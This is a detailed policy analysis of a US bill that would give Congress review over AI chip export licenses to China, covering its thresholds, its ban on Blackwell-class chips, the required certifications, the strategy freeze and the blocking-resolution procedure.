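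The bill would give Congress a chance to block particular sales of the H200 and MI325X, but it would not ban either chip. Some early coverage blurred the difference between the chips the bill would cover and those it would ban. In a line under the headline of *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, 3DTested reported that lawmakers were calling for a ban on shipments of the H200 and MI325X.

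### Which countries and companies

The introduced bill names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros." US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and the later texts drop Venezuela. They keep the other five countries and let the secretary of state add, by publishing a notice, any country that was under a US arms embargo on January 1, 2026. The secretary could add Belarus, for example, or bring Venezuela back.

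In practice, the list mainly affects China. The United States already refuses almost all such exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and none of them is a large market for AI chips.

The bill's limits would apply to any buyer that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or has an ultimate parent company there. Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would be covered because of its parent, and a French bank's office in Shanghai because of its location. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing H200 sales to either buyer, and would have to deny licenses for Blackwell chips to both.

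This definition does not cover rented computing. When a developer in Beijing rents Blackwell chips from a Malaysian company, the buyer is Malaysian. The Senate bill of April and Mast's amendment of June contain no separate rule for such rentals. According to Faisal, negotiators have since added one to the version for the defense bill, using language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. BIS could not repeal this provision, which would address the same practice as the agency's own November rule.

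### How the ban changed between versions

The sponsors' first draft had only a temporary ban. It directed Commerce to deny all licenses for covered chips until two weeks after the department had sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. After that, Commerce could in principle have licensed a Blackwell chip under the same procedure as an H200.

The amended version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on January 21 added a separate ban on Blackwell chips, which Introl's *The H200 Paradox* lists first among that version's six main provisions. The Senate bill and Mast's June proposal, formally U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), then used identical thresholds and lists of countries.

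| Version | Chips that Commerce must refuse | Countries | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | All covered chips, temporarily | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | Until 14 days after the strategy |
| Senate bill, April 2026, and Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Restricted chips | The first five, plus any that the State Department adds | No end date |
| Defense bill, as reported on December 4, 2026 | Blackwell-class chips | China and other countries of concern | At least 18 months |

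The Senate bill and Mast's amendment also keep a temporary freeze on covered chips while Commerce prepares its strategy.

The last row relies on news reports because congressional leaders had not yet released the defense bill's text, though they expected to within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final thresholds may differ from those of April and June.

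### How long the ban would last

Before July 2026, news reports described the ban as lasting two years. *Tech* (2026), a news article that Senator Jim Banks reposted on July 15, reports that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would cut the ban "from two years to 18 months."

The two-year figure seems inconsistent with the Senate bill and Mast's amendment, in which the ban never expires. It probably refers to a provision in both texts that prevents BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after Commerce submits its strategy. After that, BIS could raise the thresholds with the approval of other agencies, which would release some chips from the ban.

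If the 18 months work the same way, as a freeze on the thresholds, then "at least 18 months" is accurate, because the ban on Blackwell chips would continue after that until BIS and the other agencies agreed to relax it. But Banks describes his bill as extending the president's current policy "for 18 months," which sounds more like an expiry date. In that case, Commerce could license Blackwell chips again after 18 months unless Congress renewed the ban.

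The end date also depends on when the period starts. If the president signed the defense bill in December 2026 and the 18 months ran from then, they would end in June 2028. In the earlier texts, the period starts only when Commerce submits the strategy, and neither text sets a deadline for that. If Commerce submitted it six months after the signing, an 18-month period would end in December 2028.

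### The argument over a fixed ban

Khawam objects that a fixed ban can outlive the reasons for it, because AI chips become outdated quickly and a number in a statute stays in force until it is amended. American customers replaced the H200 with newer chips within about a year, and Nvidia is now moving to its Rubin generation. If the aim is to keep China one generation behind, which is roughly what the H200 decision did, Blackwell chips could meet that standard well before June 2028.

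Supporters of a firm line can answer that a chip's age matters less than whether China can make something similar. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of only about 8,000, while the ban starts at 21,000. Even if the next Ascend chip matches the H200, as McGuire expected, it will still be well below that threshold. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chip to grow between 2026 and 2027. On these figures, China probably still won't be able to make a chip comparable to Blackwell when the 18 months end.

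In 2025 the administration banned the H20, allowed it again, and then offered the much stronger H200. If it did the same with Blackwell, sales could reach millions of chips, by McGuire's calculation. A ban in law would prevent those sales unless Congress approved them. It would also give Beijing less reason to turn down H200s in the hope of being offered better chips.

The bill would prevent a president from offering Blackwell chips in return for a Chinese concession, even one that most of Congress would welcome, unless the law was changed first. Many of the bill's supporters see this as an advantage because they object to using chips as a bargaining tool. Congress would have regular chances to reconsider, because it passes a defense bill every year.

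Khawam's objection therefore seems fairly weak against a ban on Blackwell chips that lasts 18 months to two years. It would be stronger if the ban had no end date and Chinese chips caught up, because American companies would then lose sales without keeping comparable chips out of China.

The objection is much stronger against the date condition. Suppose that in 2028 Nvidia launches an inexpensive data-center chip with a TPP of 5,000, less than a third of the H200's. If the thresholds of April and June were still in force, Commerce would have to refuse to license the new chip for China but could still license the H200, which is faster and would be four years old by then. There is no obvious security reason for that result.

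The date condition could also slowly end the trade that the bill ostensibly only supervises. Nvidia and AMD will eventually stop making the H200 and the MI325X, and they could not replace them in China with any new data-center chip that has a TPP of 4,800 or more. Once the remaining stock was gone, Commerce would have no new chips of that class to license, even if Congress had never blocked a sale. Lawmakers who want China to have as little computing power as possible may welcome this, but those who support the bill because they want to review sales case by case have more reason to want the date condition to expire with the rest of the ban.

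## How the bill would limit Commerce's licensing powers

ECRA leaves BIS wide discretion over chip licensing. The AI OVERWATCH Act would remove much of it, even apart from the role the bill gives Congress. The most recent full texts are the Senate bill of April 2026 and Mast's June amendment, which have nearly identical licensing provisions. This section describes those two versions unless otherwise noted, because congressional leaders had not released the text of the defense bill as of December 5, 2026.

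### A license for each buyer

BIS already requires a license to send an H200 to China, but only under its own regulations, which it could rewrite. The bill would put the requirement into law for every covered chip, whether the seller ships it from the United States, reexports it from another country or transfers it inside China.

The bill would also forbid BIS to meet that requirement with a general license. A general license is a standing permission for a class of transactions, which any company that fits its terms can use without applying. BIS issued one in 2019 so that companies could keep servicing existing Huawei networks and phones after it blacklisted Huawei. Under a general license for H200 sales to, say, all Chinese internet companies, officials would never review the individual buyers.

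Senator Jim Banks describes this part of the bill as "prohibiting blanket approvals for exports." That description is accurate, but the bill sets no limit on the size of a single license, so BIS could continue approving tens of thousands of chips at a time.

### Licenses already issued

The bill would end all existing BIS licenses for covered chips going to Chinese buyers on the day it became law. That includes every license BIS has granted for H200s and AMD chips since Trump's announcement, and any that remain for the H20.

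The cancellation depends on the buyer's location as well as its nationality, so an American carmaker with a licensed data center in Shanghai would lose its license, as would Tencent. Neither text makes an exception for chips already on their way. Buyers could keep chips that have arrived, but they would need a new license to transfer them to another Chinese company.

Nvidia would lose little immediately from the cancellation, because it has already stopped shipping H200s to China. The cancellation would matter more if Beijing later relaxed its import limits, because a company with an unused license could otherwise ship tens of thousands of chips that Congress had never reviewed.

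### The freeze and the strategy

Companies could not simply reapply, because BIS would have to deny every application for a covered chip until 14 days after the commerce secretary sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." BIS would have to issue each denial within one business day of receiving the application, a rule that the original House bill lacked. The rule would prevent BIS from reviewing applications during the freeze and having approvals ready for the day it ended. Companies would have to apply again after the freeze, and their applications would also face Congress's 30-day review.

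The strategy must contain:

- a plan for the whole government "to win the artificial intelligence race," with recommended policy changes;
- an account of what it would mean for American security and the economy if China won;
- the effect of giving countries of concern access to chips, chipmaking equipment and components from the United States and its allies;
- the likely effect of chip exports on those countries' military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities;
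- an assessment of China's chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, compared with that of the United States and its allies.

The last item includes two questions from the dispute over H200 sales. Commerce must determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. David Sacks's argument for the sales depends on China doing so, and given Beijing's record, an honest answer could be awkward for the administration. Commerce must also estimate, with numbers where feasible, how capable China's AI would be if it had only domestic chips made with domestic equipment. The original House bill gave the assessment of Chinese production to the director of national intelligence. In the later texts, Commerce writes it with other departments and only coordinates with the director, so the department that grants the licenses would have more say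 over the evidence for them.

Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy. Agencies often send Congress reports late with little consequence, but a delay here would hold up the administration's own policy, because Commerce would have to refuse the H200 sales that Trump wants while it worked on the strategy. Commerce would have to write it in conjunction with the secretaries of defense, energy and state and the White House science office, so an official in one of those departments who disliked the sales could prolong the freeze by arguing over a draft. The president could overrule such an official.

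This incentive works only if the administration wants to sell the chips. An administration that came to oppose H200 sales, or wanted to withhold them during talks with Beijing, could leave the strategy unfinished and let the ban continue indefinitely.

An eager administration could also rush the strategy. The freeze ends 14 days after the strategy is submitted, and nobody has to approve it or certify that it answers the questions. Commerce could send Congress a cursory strategy on the day the president signed the bill and be taking applications again two weeks later. Lawmakers unhappy with it would have to rely on hearings or on blocking individual sales.

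Mast's amendment adds a separate report that does have a deadline. Within 180 days, and every year after, the defense secretary would have to tell Congress how the Chinese military is using AI, including how it exploits American and allied chips. The freeze does not depend on this report, but the report could give Congress some of the evidence on military use that the debate has lacked.

### Who could change the thresholds

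Under the bill, the head of BIS could still change the thresholds for covered and restricted chips, but only from 24 months after Commerce submits the strategy, and only on these conditions:

1. The change must not harm national security.
2. At least 30 days before it takes effect, Commerce must consult the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and send them an updated strategy.
3. The Operating Committee for Export Policy must approve the change by majority vote.

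The vote would be a significant change for the Operating Committee, whose chair now settles license disputes alone. If Commerce, Defense, State and Energy each had one vote, Commerce would need the support of two of the other three to raise a threshold. This would keep Commerce from acting alone, but it would do less to restrain a president determined to raise the threshold, since all four departments answer to him.

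The wait applies mainly to loosening controls. The bill also covers any chip that BIS lists under its own control entries for advanced chips. It ties the formulas for TPP and performance density to a date but does not do the same for those entries, so BIS could apparently bring more chips under congressional review at any time by adding them to its list. BIS could not remove a chip from review if the chip exceeded one of the bill's thresholds.

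The dates depend on when Commerce finishes the strategy. Suppose the president signs the bill on December 21, 2026:

| Strategy reaches Congress | Freeze ends | Thresholds can change, 24-month wait | Thresholds can change, 18-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2026 | January 4, 2027 | December 21, 2028 | June 21, 2028 |
| March 21, 2027 | April 4, 2027 | March 21, 2029 | September 21, 2028 |
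| June 21, 2027 | July 5, 2027 | June 21, 2029 | December 21, 2028 |
| December 21, 2027 | January 4, 2028 | December 21, 2029 | June 21, 2029 |

The last column is included because the Senate's change from two years to 18 months in July 2026 may apply to this wait rather than to the Blackwell ban itself. The original House bill had an 18-month wait before BIS could change the thresholds, which makes it a little more likely that the senators were restoring that figure.

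Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. With a 24-month wait, Commerce would have to submit the strategy within about a month of the signing for this administration to raise a threshold at all. With an 18-month wait, it would have until July 2027. If Commerce were slow to submit the strategy, the administration would lose H200 sales and then its chance to let Nvidia sell something better.

### Whether the bill codifies the January rule

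Banks says the bill codifies the current export controls "contained in the H200 rule." FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower claim in its endorsement. It says the bill would codify Trump's prohibition on exporting the most capable chips, such as Blackwell. The narrower claim holds up well. The broader one does not fit the texts of April and June:

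| January rule | Senate bill and Mast's amendment |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case review for the H200 | No review standard |
| Presumption of denial at a TPP of 21,000 or more | Mandatory denial |
| Presumption of denial at a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second or more | No equivalent |
| Exports of a chip to China limited to half of its US sales | No fixed limit, but Commerce certifies that the sale will not harm the US lead in installed computing power |
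| Nvidia certifies that American orders will not suffer | Commerce certifies that American supply will not suffer |
| Nvidia certifies that the chips are not for military use | Commerce certifies that the buyer has not helped, and will not help, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber forces |
| Testing by a laboratory in the United States | No equivalent |

The bill would not codify case-by-case review, the main change BIS made in January. A later administration could restore the presumption of denial as soon as it took office. BIS could still keep or drop the testing requirement and the 50 percent limit. The bill would also work against the policy of allowing sales by canceling every license granted under the January rule and blocking new ones until the strategy was done.

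The certification about buyers would change the most. The January rule covers what a customer will do with these particular chips, while the bill would require Commerce to certify that the government has "no information" that the buyer has ever supported those capabilities, even indirectly. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so it is hard to see how Commerce could truthfully certify that about any of them. Together, the four companies account for 272,000, or 31 percent, of the chips BIS had approved by May.

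Commerce would have more discretion over the certification on computing power. It could argue that a single sale is too small to do harm, since the average approval of 42,000 H200s is about 0.2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. A strict reading would rule out every sale, because any chip that goes to China narrows the American lead a little. The supply certification is easier to meet than it was in the original House bill, which required Commerce to certify that there was enough of every major component to meet all American demand. That would have been false for high-bandwidth memory throughout 2026. The later versions require only that the sale not harm the defense industrial base, including the availability of chips and components to American buyers.

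Banks's claim fits better with his description of the version that went into the Senate's defense bill in July. According to that summary, Commerce would have to certify that exports will not undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. These conditions are close to the January rule's, and Commerce could certify compliance with existing rules on users much more easily than it could vouch for Tencent's entire past. If the final text follows the summary, the bill would put much of the January rule into law but move the duty to certify from Nvidia to the government.

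The sponsors also want different things from the bill. When the senators introduced it, Banks said it would bolster Trump's national security strategy. In the same announcement (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Elizabeth Warren rejected the H200 policy, calling the sale of advanced chips to China "bad in the short run and worse in the long run." The April and June texts are closer to Warren's view than to a codification of that policy.

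### Trusted American companies abroad

One part of the bill would loosen controls. BIS requires licenses to send advanced chips to many countries besides China, so an American cloud company must apply for one to put Nvidia chips in a Saudi data center. The bill would waive this requirement for a "trusted United States person," a company that BIS has approved in advance, as long as the company or its subsidiary keeps ownership and control of the chips once they are running. The waiver would apply to all covered chips, including restricted ones such as Blackwell.

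BIS would have 90 days from enactment to ask for public comment and write the standards, until March 21, 2027, in the example above. The standards must include:

- **Ownership:** investors based in countries of concern may hold no more than 10 percent of the company in total.
- **Security:** the company must have physical and cyber protections, controls on remote access, safe procedures for repairing and disposing of chips, and checks on who its customers are.
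- **Computing power at home:** the company may not put most of its computing power outside the United States.
- **Audits:** the company must pass an audit, or attest that it complies, every year.

BIS must also prefer companies that buy from factories supporting chip manufacturing in the United States, though the annual audit need not cover this.

The bill measures the limit on foreign computing power in total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips. A company with 100,000 B200s in the United States has a TPP there of about 3.6 billion. It could match that abroad with another 100,000 B200s or with about 227,000 H200s.

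The sponsors tightened the exemption after the first draft. The original House bill waived licenses for any destination that was not a country of concern, which would have let a trusted company send chips to Belarus. The later texts exclude every country under a US arms embargo. They also clarify that the 10 percent limit applies to all such investors combined, because the first draft could be read as allowing several of them 10 percent each.

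BIS could no longer refuse a particular data center for these companies, so it would have to rely on choosing the right companies and writing good standards. The waiver depends on who owns the chips, so whether a Chinese developer could rent them would depend on how strictly BIS wrote the rules on remote access and customer checks.

### Chinese use of chips in other countries

According to Faisal, the defense bill's new provision on rented computing, which Senator Dave McCormick backs, is aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers.

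McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden already had a separate bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act. The House had passed it by February 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged senators to do the same. When McCormick introduced the Senate version, he said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). FDD Action (2026) said the act would put cloud access under the same rules as a physical shipment.

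BIS has since worked around the problem he described by controlling the chips that go into a data center, rather than the rental itself, in its November 2026 rule. Direct authority over access would also let BIS control a Chinese company's use of 500 H200s in Malaysia, which is below the November rule's threshold of about 758, or its use of chips in Virginia, which were never exported. That authority would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis if a cloud company challenged it.

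This provision could therefore add to Commerce's powers, while the rest of the bill mostly reduces them. That depends on whether lawmakers let BIS decide when to require licenses for remote access or order it to require them. News reports as of December 4 did not make clear which.

### What is known to survive in the defense bill

The table compares the texts of April and June with Banks's summary in July and Faisal's account of December 4:

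| Provision | April and June texts | July summary | December 4 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Blackwell-class chips | Yes | Yes, for 18 months | Yes, for at least 18 months |
| Individual licenses only | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| Cancellation of existing licenses | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| Freeze until the strategy | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| The strategy | Yes | Yes | No mention |
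| Exemption for trusted US companies | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| Limits on Chinese rental of chips abroad | No | No | Yes |

Press releases and short news stories leave out details, so negotiators may have kept a provision that is missing from the table. In July, Banks was presenting the bill as support for the president's policy, and the cancellation and the freeze are the two parts that most plainly contradict that policy. He therefore had reason to remove them from the bill, or to leave them out of the summary even if they were still in it.

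The freeze is the first provision to look for when the defense bill's text appears. If the bill requires the strategy but not the freeze, Commerce could keep licensing H200s, subject to Congress's review, even while the strategy remained unwritten.

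## How Congress would review and block a sale

After any freeze ended, BIS could approve H200 sales again, but it would have to send each proposed license to two congressional committees at least 30 days before issuing it. Congress could use that time to pass a law blocking the sale, but it would almost never finish in time if the president wanted the sale to go ahead. The certifications that BIS would have to send with each license might stop more sales than votes in Congress would.

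In the earlier example, Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company for a data center near Shanghai. Suppose the company isn't on any US blacklist, the bill has become law in the form Mast proposed in June 2026, and Commerce and the other departments have finished their own review and want to approve the sale.

### What BIS would send

BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a copy of Nvidia's application and the proposed license. These would show the number of chips, their technical specifications, the end user and every license condition. Under Mast's amendment, the head of BIS would also have to certify that:

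- the deal has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for ensuring that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly;
- the license will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and components to American buyers;
- it will not harm the US lead over China in installed computing power;
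- it will not harm US national security.

BIS must attach the analysis behind each certification and assess how the sale would affect American leadership, including market share, in AI models, cloud services and chips. This sale would probably have mixed effects, since 10,000 H200s would raise Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market but also help a Chinese cloud company compete. The director of national intelligence can add an alternative assessment, so lawmakers might receive conflicting opinions from the same administration.

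The AECA, the arms-sales law on which the chip bill is modeled, requires notice only of sales above certain dollar values. The chip bill has no minimum, so BIS would have to send the same package even for a single H200. If companies filed the 100 extra applications a year that BIS forecast in January, and BIS wanted to approve them all, the committees would receive about two packages a week.

Khawam expects notices to make chip sales public, as they do arms sales, and to give journalists and advocacy groups a chance to press their representatives. That seems less certain for chips, because ECRA generally keeps licensing information confidential. Mast's amendment lets a blocking resolution reveal only the quantity and specifications of the chips and the buyer's name. The public would learn the rest only if a committee chose to publish it, as Mast did with the licensing records in November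 2026.

### Whether officials could truthfully sign

The certification on military use would be the hardest for the cloud company. License conditions can only limit what a buyer does in future, so BIS would have to investigate the company's past and certify that the US government "has no information" of any such support. Surveillance is the most likely problem, because a large Chinese cloud company probably has police forces or city governments among its customers, and renting them ordinary servers could count as indirect support. One intelligence report of such a contract would make the certification false, even if the H200s never ran any police software.

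The "no information" wording also makes it easier to certify buyers that the government knows little about. Officials could hardly sign the certification for Tencent, but they could sign it more easily for a small firm founded last year, because they would have nothing on file about it. A front company would probably also be small and new, so the certification might steer sales toward the buyers most likely to pass the chips on.

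BIS must also explain how the license conditions deal with the Chinese law that requires companies to help the security services. It is hard to think of a condition that would, because the cloud company could not lawfully keep a promise to bar the military from its servers if the Chinese government ordered it to give the military access. However, the bill requires only "details" on this point, so a weak explanation might be enough.

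BIS could honestly certify that the sale would not reduce American supply if Nvidia filled the order from unsold stock. Certification would be harder to justify if Nvidia made new H200s, because their memory could otherwise have gone into 7,500 of the more powerful B200s, which American companies would probably have bought.

Officials could easily sign the certification on computing power for one sale, but would find it hard to defend for many sales combined. Because they would judge each license separately, they could sign 90 such certifications and license 900,000 chips without having to consider the total.

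The national security certification, which was not in the original House bill, is a matter of opinion, so an administration that believes H200 sales strengthen the United States could sign it sincerely.

These certification requirements could stop a sale even if Congress lacks the votes to block it. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to block a sale over a president's objection, but the head of BIS could stop one by declining to sign. The bill has no waiver for a sale that fails a certification.

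Nobody would have the job of rejecting a false certification. Committee members could argue that the 30 days had not started because BIS had not sent them a valid one, but BIS could ignore them. Suing would also be difficult, because the new provisions would become part of ECRA, which limits lawsuits against BIS.

Officials have signed doubtful certifications before. The defense act for fiscal year 2019 allowed the United States to keep refueling Saudi and Emirati warplanes over Yemen if the secretary of state certified that the two governments were trying to reduce harm to civilians. Mike Pompeo certified this in September 2018, a month after a coalition airstrike killed dozens of children on a school bus.

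The certifications would therefore work best on officials who are reluctant to sign something false or who expect a hostile committee to question them about it later. They may also get weaker, because the version Senator Jim Banks described in July leaves out the buyer's past. But that version's certification on remote access would be awkward for a company that rents out computing power.

### Thirty days to pass a law

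To block a sale, both chambers of Congress would have to pass a joint resolution. Like a bill, the resolution would then need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

The original House bill gave these resolutions a fast track. In the Senate, it applied a procedure that Congress created for arms sales in 1976. If a committee has not acted on a resolution within ten days, any senator who supports it can ask the full Senate to take it up. The procedure limits debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster, and a simple majority can pass the resolution.

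The House fast track is weaker. A motion to take up the resolution is "highly privileged," meaning it goes ahead of most other business, but only after the committee has sent the resolution to the floor. If the committee does nothing, members can try to force a vote with a discharge petition, but not until the committee has had the resolution for 30 days on which the House was in session. By then, BIS could have issued the license.

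Suppose the committees receive the notice about the cloud company on April 12, 2027. The following schedule assumes that Congress has the fast track and that almost nothing goes wrong:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, April 12 | The committees receive the notice |
| 1 | Tuesday, April 13 | Members introduce a resolution in both chambers |
| 11 | Friday, April 23 | Senators can move to take it out of committee |
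| 15 | Tuesday, April 27 | The Senate passes it |
| 17 | Thursday, April 29 | The House passes it |
| 18 | Friday, April 30 | Congress sends it to the president |
| 29 | Tuesday, May 11 | Last day for it to become law within the window |
| 30 | Wednesday, May 12 | BIS can issue the license; last day for a veto |
| 31 | Thursday, May 13 | The chambers can vote to override |

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a resolution, and in this example the tenth day is May 12. The president could wait until that morning, let BIS issue the license and then veto the resolution. Congress would have missed the deadline even though it passed the resolution in 17 days, which is very fast.

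The process could go faster if both committees wanted to block the sale and did not use their full ten days. To leave one day for an override, Congress would have to send the resolution to the president by April 28. If the president vetoed it on the last possible day, May 10, both chambers would have to override the veto on May 11. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

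A president who no longer wanted the sale to go ahead could sign the resolution immediately, but could also just tell Commerce to refuse the license.

### The missing fast track

The more recent texts leave out the fast track, and the Senate bill does not mention blocking resolutions at all:

| Version | Wait before BIS can issue a license | Blocking resolution | Fast track |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
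| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | No mention | No |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Yes | No |
| Defense bill, as reported on December 4, 2026 | 30 days | Yes | No mention |

Summaries by the bill's supporters follow the same pattern. In January, FDD Action (2026) explained that Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. Its April summary of the Senate bill listed certifications and a 30-day notice but no such resolution. The last row of the table relies on Faisal, who reports that the defense bill would give Congress 30 days to block licenses.

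Congress can pass a law against a sale even if no earlier law provides for a blocking resolution, so leaving out the resolution matters less than leaving out the fast track. Without the fast track, opponents of a resolution could filibuster, and the Senate would need 60 votes to end debate. A majority often falls short of that. In July 2026, for example, senators voted 50 to 46 to move ahead with their own version of the defense bill, but the motion failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

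A coalition large enough to override a veto would already have the 60 votes, so the fast track would only save it time. It would matter more to a coalition of 51 to 59 senators, which 41 senators could otherwise block. With the fast track, the coalition could pass the resolution and, if the House agreed, make the president choose between accepting it and publicly vetoing a measure against selling AI chips to China.

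### Notices before a recess

The 30 days are calendar days, and BIS would choose when they start. According to Khawam, the version the House committee approved in January 2026 doubled the wait to 60 days during the summer recess. The April and June texts apply the longer wait to notices sent from July 10 to September 7.

A notice sent on Friday, July 9, 2027, would miss the extension by a day. BIS could issue the license on August 8, but Congress usually leaves for its summer recess around the end of July. Neither text has an extension for the winter holidays. If BIS sent a notice on December 17, the wait would end on January 16, and Congress would probably be away for much of that time.

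The summer extension in Mast's amendment also has a flaw, because it lengthens BIS's wait but not Congress's deadline for blocking a sale. If BIS sent the notice on July 12, it would have to wait until September 10 to approve the license. A blocking resolution would still count only if it became law in the first 30 days, which would end in mid-August with most members out of Washington. This looks like a drafting mistake, and negotiators could correct it in a few words.

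### What the committees could do alone

Some press coverage gave the impression that the two committees could stop a sale themselves. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reported that the bill would give the committees 30 days to review and "potentially block" licenses. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, said the bill would give Congress "veto power" over AI export licenses.

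Neither committee could veto a license. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive decision of this kind, so Congress could not give the committees that power. BIS could still issue the license on day 30 even if both committees voted unanimously against it. Congress as a whole could block the license only by passing a law, which it can already do.

The committees could still make a sale unpleasant for the administration by calling the head of BIS to a hearing, asking for the intelligence on the buyer, or publishing the license. In the House, a committee majority that supported the sale could also keep a resolution against it from reaching the floor for the whole 30 days.

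### After the license

Congress could still pass a law against the sale after the window had closed. If it overrode the veto on May 20, the resolution would prohibit the export from that day, and Nvidia could no longer ship any chips still in the United States. Congress can likewise stop an arms sale by law at any time until delivery.

Chips could reach China before Congress passed a law to block the sale. If Nvidia already had 10,000 H200s in an American warehouse, a laboratory might test samples and Nvidia might ship the order within days of getting the license. Congress could not recall the chips after they arrived. A late law would have more effect on a license for 100,000 chips that Nvidia planned to deliver over a year, because it could stop the remaining shipments.

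Opponents of a sale could also wait for the annual defense bill, which is much harder for a president to veto than a resolution about one Chinese company. The Congressional Research Service calculates that since fiscal year 1977 these bills have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins, or in mid-November. Nvidia would have about six months to ship under a license issued in May, so a provision in the defense bill would be more useful for preventing later sales than for stopping that one.

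### The record on arms sales

Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) called the bill's procedure "arms-sale style" oversight. Under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval in the 50 years since this system began, none of which blocked a sale.

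Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, over missiles for Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62, both well above the two thirds needed to override a veto. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The override then failed in the Senate by one vote, with 66 senators in favor and 34 against.

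The process can take more than twice as long as the chip bill would allow, as it did in 2019. On May 24, the Trump administration declared an emergency and skipped congressional review of 22 arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 on June 20, and the House passed three of them on July 17. Trump vetoed those three on July 24. On July 29, 66 days after the emergency declaration, the Senate failed to override the vetoes, with no more than 46 votes to override any of them.

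The 2019 case also suggests that BIS could easily make sales harder to block by sending many notices at once. If it sent 20 on the same day, Congress would probably have to pass 20 resolutions, since each one would concern a particular buyer and quantity.

None of the 300 attempts to block a sale has succeeded, which shows that the threat of a formal block is weak. It does not prove that the system is useless, because members introduce many resolutions as protests that they know will fail, and an administration may drop a sale that it expects to lose. Saudi Arabia did not get the Stingers in that package, even though Congress lost the vote. Still, there is little reason to expect the threat to be stronger for chips. The House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to review sales, but many of the same Republicans might hesitate to override a president of their own party on a particular sale.

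### No emergency waiver

The AECA lets the president skip congressional review by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale, as Trump did in 2019. Neither the April nor the June text of the chip bill has such a waiver, so BIS would have to wait the full 30 days for every H200 license.

Khawam finds the missing waiver defensible for the ban on stronger chips, because the AECA covers sales to allies who may be at war, whereas no plausible emergency would require the United States to rush AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. The same argument applies equally well to the H200. The lack of a waiver would mainly delay routine business. For example, if some H200s failed at an American carmaker's licensed data center in Shanghai, the company might have to wait a month for replacements unless its license already allowed for spares, which would be inconvenient but hardly an emergency.

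### Informal holds

Khawam argues that Congress has its real influence over arms sales before the formal notice arrives. Since 1976, the State Department has told the committees about planned sales in confidence. The present system, called tiered review, usually gives them 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the destination. Committee staff ask for classified briefings, look into who will use the weapons, and raise objections. A committee's chair or ranking member (its senior minority-party member) can place a hold on a sale, and the committee and the department then negotiate. A 2020 inspector general's report found that the department "generally will not formally notify" Congress of a sale while a hold is in place.

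No law requires any of this. According to Khawam, it has lasted because both branches benefit. The executive avoids public fights that could damage relations with the buyer's government and avoids provoking Congress into passing tighter laws. After the emergency sales of 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish the waiver. Congress gets time to examine a sale and a chance to change it without a floor vote.

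The system also depends on the executive's cooperation. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a committee hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The committee's only remedy was a joint resolution.

The chip bill does not provide for an informal stage. Khawam thinks writing one into law would probably do harm, since holds work because they are voluntary and confidential, and a legally binding hold could be unconstitutional. But without one, Congress would have 30 days to study a complicated sale and pass a law blocking it. Khawam doubts informal consultation would develop, because the sponsors designed the bill to constrain an administration that opposes it.

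A hold is useful when the person placing it wants something the administration can give, such as fewer weapons or a promise about how the buyer will use them. Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member on the Senate Banking Committee in 2026, opposes any sale of advanced chips to China. If she placed a hold on the cloud company's license, changing the quantity or conditions would probably not satisfy her. The administration would in effect give up its policy if it respected such holds, so it would probably refuse to start.

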